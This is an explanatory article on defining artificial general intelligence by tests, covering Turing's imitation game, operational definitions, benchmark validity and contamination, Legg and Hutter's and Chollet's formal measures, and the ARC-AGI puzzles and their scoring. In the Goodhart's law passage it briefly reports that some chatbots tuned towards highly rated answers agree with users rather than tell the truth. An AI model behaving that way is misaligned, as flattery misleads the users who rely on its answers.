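# Benchmarks as Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence, and Their Critics

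## What it means to define general intelligence by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. The chess computers of the 1990s could beat a world champion but do nothing else. An AGI could presumably also hold a conversation, learn an unfamiliar job and notice when a plan has stopped working. People agree on little beyond this rough definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) traces the term's popularity to researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s who felt that their field had become limited to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to the larger goal. Science News's *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including fixing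 a car. After robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks that a person could do at a computer, or to the economically valuable ones among them.

Researchers who cannot settle what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means often name a test instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. Someone who proposes a benchmark for AGI is suggesting that researchers judge systems by their scores instead of arguing about the definition.

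Defining AGI by a test is attractive because the term has practical consequences. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can tell when such systems have arrived without first deciding which work counts and who makes the comparison. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also made some of Microsoft's rights depend on the arrival of AGI, apparently until April 2026, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

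Forecasts have the same problem. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum in 2025 about a panel on which one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had. They were probably disagreeing about what AGI means rather than about any particular machine. This does little harm on a panel, but people who bet on when AGI will arrive need to agree on what would settle the bet, and lawmakers who write AGI into a rule need to know which systems the rule covers.

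### Turing's substitution

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is the most famous attempt to replace a definition of intelligence with a test, and one of the earliest. Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms. He reasoned that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could settle the question, which he found absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

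In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, which anyone can answer by running both versions many times and counting the mistakes.

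Typed messages hide the participants' voices and bodies, while the questions can cover almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition. The witness takes about thirty seconds to do the addition and gets it wrong by 100. Turing may or may not have intended the error, but a mistake like this would help a machine pass for a person.

Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he admitted that he could not abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether his test was a fair substitute for it. People have had the same disagreement about every later test.

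The replacement was also less exact than it looks. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some commentators treat this prediction as the pass mark. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and still others compare its success with that of the man in the original game. If interrogators identify the machine correctly 65 per cent of the time, it passes under the first rule and fails under the second. The third rule can't be applied until someone measures how well men impersonate women. Turing also did not say how many rounds to play.

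### Bridgman's ruler

Turing's approach resembles an older idea from physics, the operational definition, which gives a term's meaning as the procedure for deciding whether it applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), and his reasons for it came from his experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory had created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. All the known gauges broke down at such pressures, so it was unclear what it meant to claim a certain pressure.

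Bridgman's main example was length. A ruler can measure a table but not the distance to the Moon, which is found by timing a light signal there and back. A signal to a distant star would take years or centuries to return, so astronomers rely on longer chains of inference. Bridgman held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", so length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts and ought to have two names. He let scientists keep a single name where both procedures apply and give the same number, but only as a practical convenience. He did not take the agreement as proof that the two procedures measure one thing.

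Critics turned this consequence into a standard objection. If each procedure defines its own concept, every new instrument adds a new concept. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1966 that concepts of length and temperature would then multiply endlessly, and that scientists would lose the simple, unified account of nature they are looking for. Physicists can at least answer that a theory of light and space explains why the ruler and the light signal agree.

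Tests of AGI are in a worse position because no accepted theory of general intelligence explains which result to trust when they disagree. If two benchmarks each define AGI, one system can be an AGI by the first and not by the second. On Bridgman's strict view, the proposers of the two benchmarks are not rivals, because they are using one name for two things.

A second objection, which applies even more directly to benchmarks, is that if a concept means only what a procedure measures, the procedure is correct by definition, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it is a good one. This problem arose in psychology with Edwin Boring, who held that measurable intelligence is simply what intelligence tests test. *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a 2026 paper, grants that Boring's definition is clear, practical and well correlated with things like academic achievement, but finds it inadequate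 for subjects that are not human. This seems right, because the correlation between test scores and success at school was found in people, and it may not hold for a machine that reaches the same score in a different way.

Boring meant his definition to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend" it. Later psychologists in the same tradition went further and treated operational definitions as provisional statements of which observations they would take as signs of the thing they were studying. An AGI benchmark can also be treated as a provisional sign, but then its proposer has to say what a pass is a sign of, and how strong a sign.

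### Four claims about one test

People who propose a test of AGI may be making any of four claims. The first is that the test defines AGI, so that "AGI" just means "whatever passes". The second is that passing is sufficient, meaning that everything that passes is an AGI, though some AGIs might fail. The third is that passing is necessary, meaning that nothing that fails is an AGI, though some systems that pass might not be one. The fourth is only that the score is evidence, which should make a reasonable person more or less confident that the system is an AGI.

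| Claim | If a system passes | If a system fails |
|---|---|---|
| The test defines AGI | It is an AGI | It is not an AGI |
| Passing is sufficient | It is an AGI | Nothing follows |
| Passing is necessary | It may or may not be an AGI | It is not an AGI |
| The score is evidence | AGI is more likely than before | AGI is less likely than before |

Defining AGI by a benchmark is a stronger claim than saying that passing the benchmark is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Acids turn blue litmus paper red, and almost nothing else does. But chemists do not define "acid" as "something that turns litmus red", so they can discover that a batch of paper is faulty. Someone who defines AGI by a benchmark cannot consistently call the benchmark faulty, because passing it is what they mean by AGI.

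If a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plays Turing's game and fools its interrogators as often as a person would, the positions in the table lead to different conclusions. Someone who thinks passing is sufficient for thinking must say that the model thinks. Someone who thinks passing is only necessary can say that the model has avoided disqualification and that the question is still open. Someone who treats the result as evidence becomes more confident that the model thinks, by an amount that depends on how long the sessions lasted and how skilled the interrogators were. All three can accept every transcript and still disagree. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a similar split in the real debate, between people who believe that language models have passed and infer that they show intelligence, and others who grant the pass but deny the intelligence. A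 further group denies that the models have passed, which is a dispute about the scoring rules.

Readers disagree about what Turing was claiming. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought doing well in the game was sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and so not a definition. In 1952 he said that he did not want to define thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets him as saying that success in the game is probabilistic evidence of thinking. It also cites Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who in 2020 called the test necessary but insufficient. François Chollet, an AI researcher who built a test of his own, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that Turing meant the game largely as a device in a philosophical argument, and that the field was wrong to adopt it as a goal. Turing cannot have believed that passing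 was necessary, because he conceded that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and lose the game for that reason.

The best-known attack on the claim that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence comes from the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine that stores a reply for every possible input at every stage of a conversation. It would talk exactly as a person does and, in Block's view, have the intelligence of a toaster. Defenders of the test answer that no such machine could exist. Drew McDermott calculated that a table covering just 50 exchanges would need a number of entries more than 22,000 digits long, far more than the observable universe could hold. This is a good reply, but it rules out only one way of faking intelligence, and it works only because conversation is open-ended. A machine can pass a benchmark of 500 fixed questions with a table of 500 entries,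 which any developer who has seen the questions can fill in.

Newer tests also fall in different parts of the table. *A Definition of AGI* presents its framework, which scores a system across human mental abilities, as a definition. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, a speaker for the ARC Prize, which promotes Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, gave a necessary condition instead, saying that AGI has not arrived as long as people can find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. By that standard, an unsolved puzzle set counts against AGI, but solving it is not enough to establish AGI because people may still find other such problems.

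### What stands between a score and a conclusion

Anyone who gives up the definitional claim has to connect the score to something beyond the test. Psychologists call this a construct, a property such as general intelligence that people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into the phenomenon, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

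Benchmark designers can easily choose tasks that don't measure the ability they want to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is poor evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers. The team reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

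Bridgman's condition for keeping a single name was that different procedures agree where they overlap, and a similar check can be used to assess validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether tests with the same label rank models in similar ways, using 56 benchmarks, and finds that some do not. Accuracy on BBQ, which its makers present as a test of social bias, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so BBQ may be a mislabeled reasoning test. Agreement with the other bias benchmarks would not have proved the label right, since several tests can share a mistake.

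Most proposals for AGI also need a human baseline, the performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Without one, a score of 80% could be far above or far below human performance. Turing built a baseline into his game, which compares the machine's success with a man's. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in only 32.4% of the articles they reviewed.

A system's training data may also contain the test tasks or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. This is the practical version of Block's table, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that outsiders often cannot tell how far training data and test data overlap. The usual defence is a private test set, which the benchmark's owners keep from AI developers so that nobody can train a system on it. This defence depends on who has access to the set. In early 2025 Science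 News reported that OpenAI's o3 model had solved more than a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data while developing the model. That access makes the score harder to interpret, though it does not show that o3 had memorised anything.

Even a benchmark whose answers have not leaked can become saturated, meaning that systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 benchmarks and finds that private test sets did little to prevent saturation, while a benchmark's age and scale strongly predicted it. Keeping a test set private can stop a system from memorising the answers, but systems can still get better at the task. Saturation also differs from reaching human level, because the leading systems' scores can cluster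 near a ceiling unrelated to human performance.

A claim that a model passed a test may be a claim about the model together with its harness, the software that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions during the test. A language model that only produces text cannot click on anything until a harness turns its text into clicks. One harness may also supply a calculator or a long memory that another lacks, so two teams can test the same model and report different scores.

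According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Nguyen gives the example of flattery. Developers tune chatbots towards answers that people rate highly, and some chatbots end up agreeing with their users rather than telling the truth. A benchmark for AGI is especially vulnerable to this because its proposers publish it as a goal. Developers who optimise for the score may raise it without raising general ability by the same amount, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of general ability than it was before they aimed at it.

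## General intelligence as learning in unfamiliar settings

Developers can prepare a system for chess, or for an exam whose format they know, but not for a task they have never seen. High scores on unfamiliar tasks are therefore hard to fake, which makes these tasks appealing to people who want to test for general intelligence. Such tasks also fit the way people judge each other, since someone who learns a new job in a week usually seems cleverer than someone who has done the same job competently for years.

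Two mathematical definitions of intelligence build on this idea. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published one in 2007 that covers every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet published a competing definition in 2019, along with the first ARC-AGI puzzles.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the informal definitions they had collected from experts into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part mathematically.

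An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. On each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. A good player also keeps count and changes the guess if the coins seem biased. Chess and school exams fit the same scheme, as long as someone decides when to give the reward.

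Universal intelligence combines an agent's results in all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$.
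- $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because a finite total cannot be divided equally among infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same rule. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. An examiner marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

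The cap on total reward keeps the sum finite without requiring a fixed discount rate. Researchers often use such a rate to give distant rewards less weight. But at any fixed rate, the agent ignores nearly everything beyond some horizon, and there is always a task that requires looking further ahead.

The formula ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low despite earning a lot of reward at chess, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest. Nobody can build it, but it is defined as considering every computable environment that fits its experience and picking the action with the highest expected reward.

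Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would fall on their scale. Because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. The scale has a maximum but no known human score, which makes it hard to use for deciding when AI has reached human level.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because it depends on $K$, which nobody can calculate. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a programmer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify which ones.

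Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were proposing a definition rather than a test. They compared it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they instead defined it as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter preferred to keep the definition separate from the tests and improve the tests. Bridgman, who identified a concept with the procedure for measuring it, would have had to reject this approach.

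### Running the uncomputable test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score without calculating $K$. They generated programs by choosing bits at random and used each program as an environment. Any given program is half as likely to come up as a program one bit shorter, so simple environments appear more often and therefore get more weight in the estimate.

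Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. Each program read the agent's actions and output a reward and an observation. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in one turn, since in practice a program that runs too long is as useless as one that never stops. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

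With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first, followed by several simple learners and then the random agent. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn.

The choice of programming language is a more serious problem, because the length of the shortest program for an environment depends on it. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment, but even 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million. A language built around lists gives short programs and large weights to environments that involve lists, and one built around logical rules does the same for logical environments. Legg and Veness called this perhaps the most worrying potential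 problem with the measure. They were encouraged that small changes to BF left their results much the same and that BF was the first language they had tried, but the evidence is thin because it was also the only one.

Some critics object to using simplicity at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems good for anyone interested in practical ability, because the environments people care about need not have short programs. Legg and Veness inspected their own environments and found many of the programs with about 30 symbols incomprehensible.

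Legg and Veness also mention a related experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people and a simple learning algorithm the same small artificial environments. The people did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. If so, the result of comparing humans with machines depends heavily on who chooses the environments.

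### Chollet's definition

Chollet thinks that a single scale for all possible intelligences is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he compares general intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, even though the human body evolved on the savanna, but could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest one. Chollet concludes that intelligence is only general within some range of tasks, and that researchers can currently make sensible assessments only within the range of human tasks.

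He also objects to using skill as a measure of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and an ability to learn chess is probably useful for learning other things. The same inference fails for a machine built to play chess, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

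Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they did not know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. To compare systems that differ in knowledge and practice, he needs a way to measure both.

Chollet uses the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter, and writes it $H$. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that performs a task well enough. $H(Sol)$ is its length, and $H(Sol \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that can produce $Sol$ from information $X$. He then defines three quantities, each as a share of $H(Sol)$.

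**Priors** are what the system has before training. If $IS_0$ is the system in its initial state, then

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

**Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. At each step $t$, Chollet asks how much closer the new data could bring the system to the solution, and he adds up the steps:

$$X = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \big[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \big]$$

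(Chollet writes $E$ for experience, but above it denotes the set of environments.) Repeated data does not count against a fast learner that has already absorbed it, because it is no longer new, but it counts again against a slow learner that has not.

**Generalization difficulty** measures how far the task goes beyond its training examples. $TrainSol$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on those examples:

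$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Chollet does not think that finding the simplest rule that fits the data is enough for intelligence, because that rule can fail on new cases. Suppose the training examples are two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". One of the shortest programs that fits them outputs "true" for anything above zero. If a new point at −0.1 has the label "true", this program gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

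The complete formula, for a system that has to reach a set level of skill, is

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + X} \right]$$

$T$ is a task within the chosen scope, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value someone places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that leads the system to a good enough solution, and $p_C$ is its probability. A system scores highly if it learns valuable tasks that differ a lot from its training, while starting with little relevant knowledge and needing little experience. Courses of training that end in failure add nothing to the score, so a system that learns unreliably scores lower.

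As an invented example, suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A system starts with 100 of those bits and receives the other 900 in training, so $P$ is 0.1 and $X$ is 0.9. If the initial system and the simplest program that fits the training examples together lack 600 bits of the solution, $GD$ is 0.6. The ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. A slower learner that needs the equivalent of 1,900 bits of training gets 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.3. A system whose developers built in the whole solution has a $P$ of 1 and a $GD$ of 0, so it scores zero on this task however well it performs.

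The zero follows from what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization. Machine-learning researchers usually count a case as new if the system has not seen it before, but Chollet also requires that the developers have not seen it, because they can build their own solution into the system. If a programmer studies a set of puzzles and writes a rule for each, the programmer has done the part that takes intelligence. A test of this kind of generalization therefore needs tasks that the developers have never seen.

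Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, since $H$ is uncomputable for the same reason as $K$. Someone must also choose the scope and the values $\omega_T$, which Chollet openly calls subjective. He claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. That concession supports using efficient learning as evidence of general intelligence, but not as its definition.

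### How a grid puzzle works

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet first called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 examples, each pairing an input grid with its output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

In one puzzle from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. The table below shows a simplified version, with single rows instead of full grids. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

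| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | B · · R · | B R · · · |
| Test | · R · · · · B | ? |

Several rules fit Example 1. Red might move three cells to the right, move right until something blocks it, or move towards blue. In Example 2, red moves two cells to the left, which rules out the first two. Moving towards blue until they touch fits both examples. In the test row, this rule puts red in the sixth cell, so the answer is · · · · · R B.

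A solver needs some prior knowledge to get this far. It has to treat the red cell in the output as the same object as the red cell in the input, and it helps to expect objects to stop when they collide. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to be born with or acquire very early. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things.

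The real grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The solver chooses the size of the output grid and fills in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid. Other puzzles involve continuing a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle, or counting shapes to find the most common one. Each puzzle has its own rule, so learning to solve one gives limited help with the next. Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and kept 200 as a private test set.

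These design choices stand in for the parts of his formula. Core knowledge roughly equalizes priors between people and machines, the small number of examples limits experience, and the private puzzles preserve generalization difficulty. But nobody calculates these quantities, and the score is just the percentage of puzzles solved. A system that generates millions of candidate rules and keeps one that works gets the same credit as a person who sees the answer in seconds.

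Chollet was aware of this and suggested that a better test would let the solver ask for new inputs, propose answers and get feedback until it mastered the rule. The score would depend on how much feedback the solver needed, which is much closer to measuring how efficiently it learns.

### ARC-AGI-2

The next version, from March 2025, kept the old format and made the reasoning harder. By then, AI systems that reason at length before answering had made progress on the original puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the new puzzles require the solver to apply several rules in sequence or to treat shapes as symbols. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1.

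Chollet had originally relied on three people with high IQs, at least one of whom solved each puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation recruited more than 400 people with no training in the task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and that at least two of them solved each puzzle that made the final set. This shows that each puzzle is within reach of ordinary people, but not that an ordinary person could solve them all.

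### ARC-AGI-3

In both earlier versions, the solver has all the evidence from the start. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games in which the player has to find the evidence. Leading AI systems scored below 1% at first, though later systems have done far better.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. The AI's instructions say only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

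The ARC Prize Foundation designed this format to test four abilities: exploring, modeling how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By its standard, an AI beats ARC-AGI-3 when it needs no more actions than people do, on average, across the private games, which it has never seen.

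LS20, a game described in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows what this involves. The player carries a symbol and has to rotate or recolour it until it matches a target, then reach the goal before running out of energy. Refuelling stations restore energy, but each works only once. In one experiment, an AI assumed it could reuse the stations. It carried on for 42 actions after the game first contradicted its expectations, went back to a spent station and ran out of energy.

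Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers excluded numbers, letters, recognisable objects such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also replaced each game's public name with a four-character code, because a title might give away the goal.

To keep the games different, the designers used a rough version of Chollet's complexity measure. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers also used random play to find levels that a player could win by luck. Their limit was one win in 10,000 attempts, though they were more lenient with tutorials, and random play beats the first level of LS20 about once in 355 attempts.

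In human testing in San Francisco, 486 members of the public with varied jobs made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. Many games had six or more successes. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

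The finished benchmark has 135 games. The 25 public ones are easier and serve mainly as a demonstration. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, whose owners could in principle see the games as the models play them. The remaining 55 are for a competition with tighter security.

### The action-efficiency score

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI used, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

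$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The ARC Prize Foundation sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.

If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI needs 20, its ratio is 0.5. Squaring that gives 0.25, so the AI gets 25% of the credit for the level. It would get 44% with 15 actions and 1% with 100.

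The cap prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the results. The paper's text limits an AI's score on a level to 115%, but its printed equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) gives the formula with the cap applied after squaring, which agrees with the text.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If an AI completes $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, its score for the game is

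$$G = \min\left( \frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{1 + 2 + \dots + n} \right)$$

with $S_l$ equal to zero for every level it did not finish. Suppose that a game has six levels, so that the weights add up to 21. An AI matches the human baseline on levels 1 to 3, needs twice as many actions on level 4 and never finishes level 5. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 + (4 × 0.25) = 7 points out of 21, or 33%. The other term in the formula is a limit based on the levels completed, here 10/21 or 48%, and it stops an AI from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the early ones. The overall score is the average across all games.

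The Foundation squares the ratio of human to AI actions because it thought half credit for twice the actions was too generous. Any such choice is partly a matter of taste, and this one makes the final percentage easy to misread. An AI could win every game and still score only 25% if it used exactly twice as many actions as humans.

The Foundation also stops an AI that has used five times the human median on a level, because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It argues that this hardly affects the score, since an AI that slow could earn only about 4% of the level's credit. This is true for the level where the AI is stopped, but the levels come in order, so an AI stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at level 3, where it might have done better.

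### Why count actions and not computation?

Only actions that affect the game count towards the score. An AI can reason for hours, write programs or simulate thousands of possible moves without lowering its score.

The ARC Prize Foundation gives several reasons for counting actions. Doing so penalises systems that try everything until something works. Taking fewer actions also means using less data and facing less danger, which matters outside games, where a wrong move can do harm. Most importantly, an action such as a key press is the same for a person and a machine, whereas nobody knows how to compare an hour of human thought with an hour on a computer chip. The choice also follows Chollet's original formula, which measures how efficiently a system uses information. He listed computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add. The Foundation reports the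 cost of each run separately from the score.

The weakness of the choice is that an AI can replace actions with computation. Zeng and colleagues built software to do this. The AI writes a program that imitates the game, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to search for a good plan before making a move. With one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, the software finished the 25 public games in 57% of the number of actions humans took.

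Planning ahead is fair, and people do it too, but another of their experiments shows how much of the score can come from planning rather than learning. They ran an AI on level 5 of LS20 with and without the tool that searches for plans. Without the tool, the AI entered the level with a program that correctly reproduced all 252 moves it had seen, so it had apparently learned the rules that mattered up to that point. It still took 233 actions to finish the level because it worked out its routes by hand, compared with 65 actions when it had the tool. If the baseline were 65 actions, the slower run would earn about 8% of the credit.

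A low score can therefore mean that an AI failed to understand the game, or that it understood it but planned badly. The Foundation deliberately counts exploration and execution together, since a player needs both to win. This is reasonable for a test of overall competence, but it fits less closely with Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is about acquiring skill.

### Does core knowledge favour human perception?

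A person playing ARC-AGI-3 sees a coloured picture and immediately picks out walls, objects and paths. A language model may get the same frame as a list of 4,096 numbers. Banwait argues that this difference, rather than poor planning, explains most of the models' failures.

Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of LS20 in several forms. With only numbers, the model spent 200 to 300 actions bumping into walls and never finished. With a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions. With a picture and a description of the layout, it needed 12, and when it could also write code, it needed 6. The human baseline is about 10. The differences are large, but they come from a single trial of one model on one easy level, so they show only that the format can matter, not how often it does.

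The ARC Prize Foundation denies that perception is the limiting factor. Its evidence is a variant of a game called TR87, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that a Duke University team wrote to support it. The format of the game was the same both times, so the model must have been able to get the information it needed. In a different game, the model scored 0% both with and without the software.

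This reply is only partly convincing, because the Duke software let the model write code to extract and transform information from earlier frames, which may have compensated for poor perception. The experiment shows that the number format does not make the games impossible for a model, but models and people may still start on unequal terms.

A broader objection concerns core knowledge itself, since puzzles about objects, collisions and symmetry suit a mind that evolved to deal with such things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* concedes this but defends the approach. Every test assumes some prior knowledge, and Chollet thinks a fair test states its assumptions openly and keeps them close to what all people share. He wanted to measure a human-like form of intelligence, so in his view a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He also admitted that psychologists have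 not settled what people know innately, and that the puzzles may not capture it well.

The games probably rely on more than innate knowledge. LS20 has levels, limited lives and refuelling stations, which are common in video games. Most members of the public have presumably played video games, though current AI systems have also been trained on a lot of text about them.

Other researchers have tried to do without human knowledge altogether. Šprogar (2025), in *AGITB*, proposes a test in which a system has to predict streams of binary signals, with no images, language or prior training. A system that has received no input must predict nothing, because any other prediction would reveal a built-in assumption. Šprogar maintains that humans meet all its requirements, but concedes that nobody can check this directly, because some requirements involve comparing the internal states of two systems,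 which nobody can do with two brains. The test avoids favouring human perception, but only by giving up the direct comparison with people that a human baseline provides.

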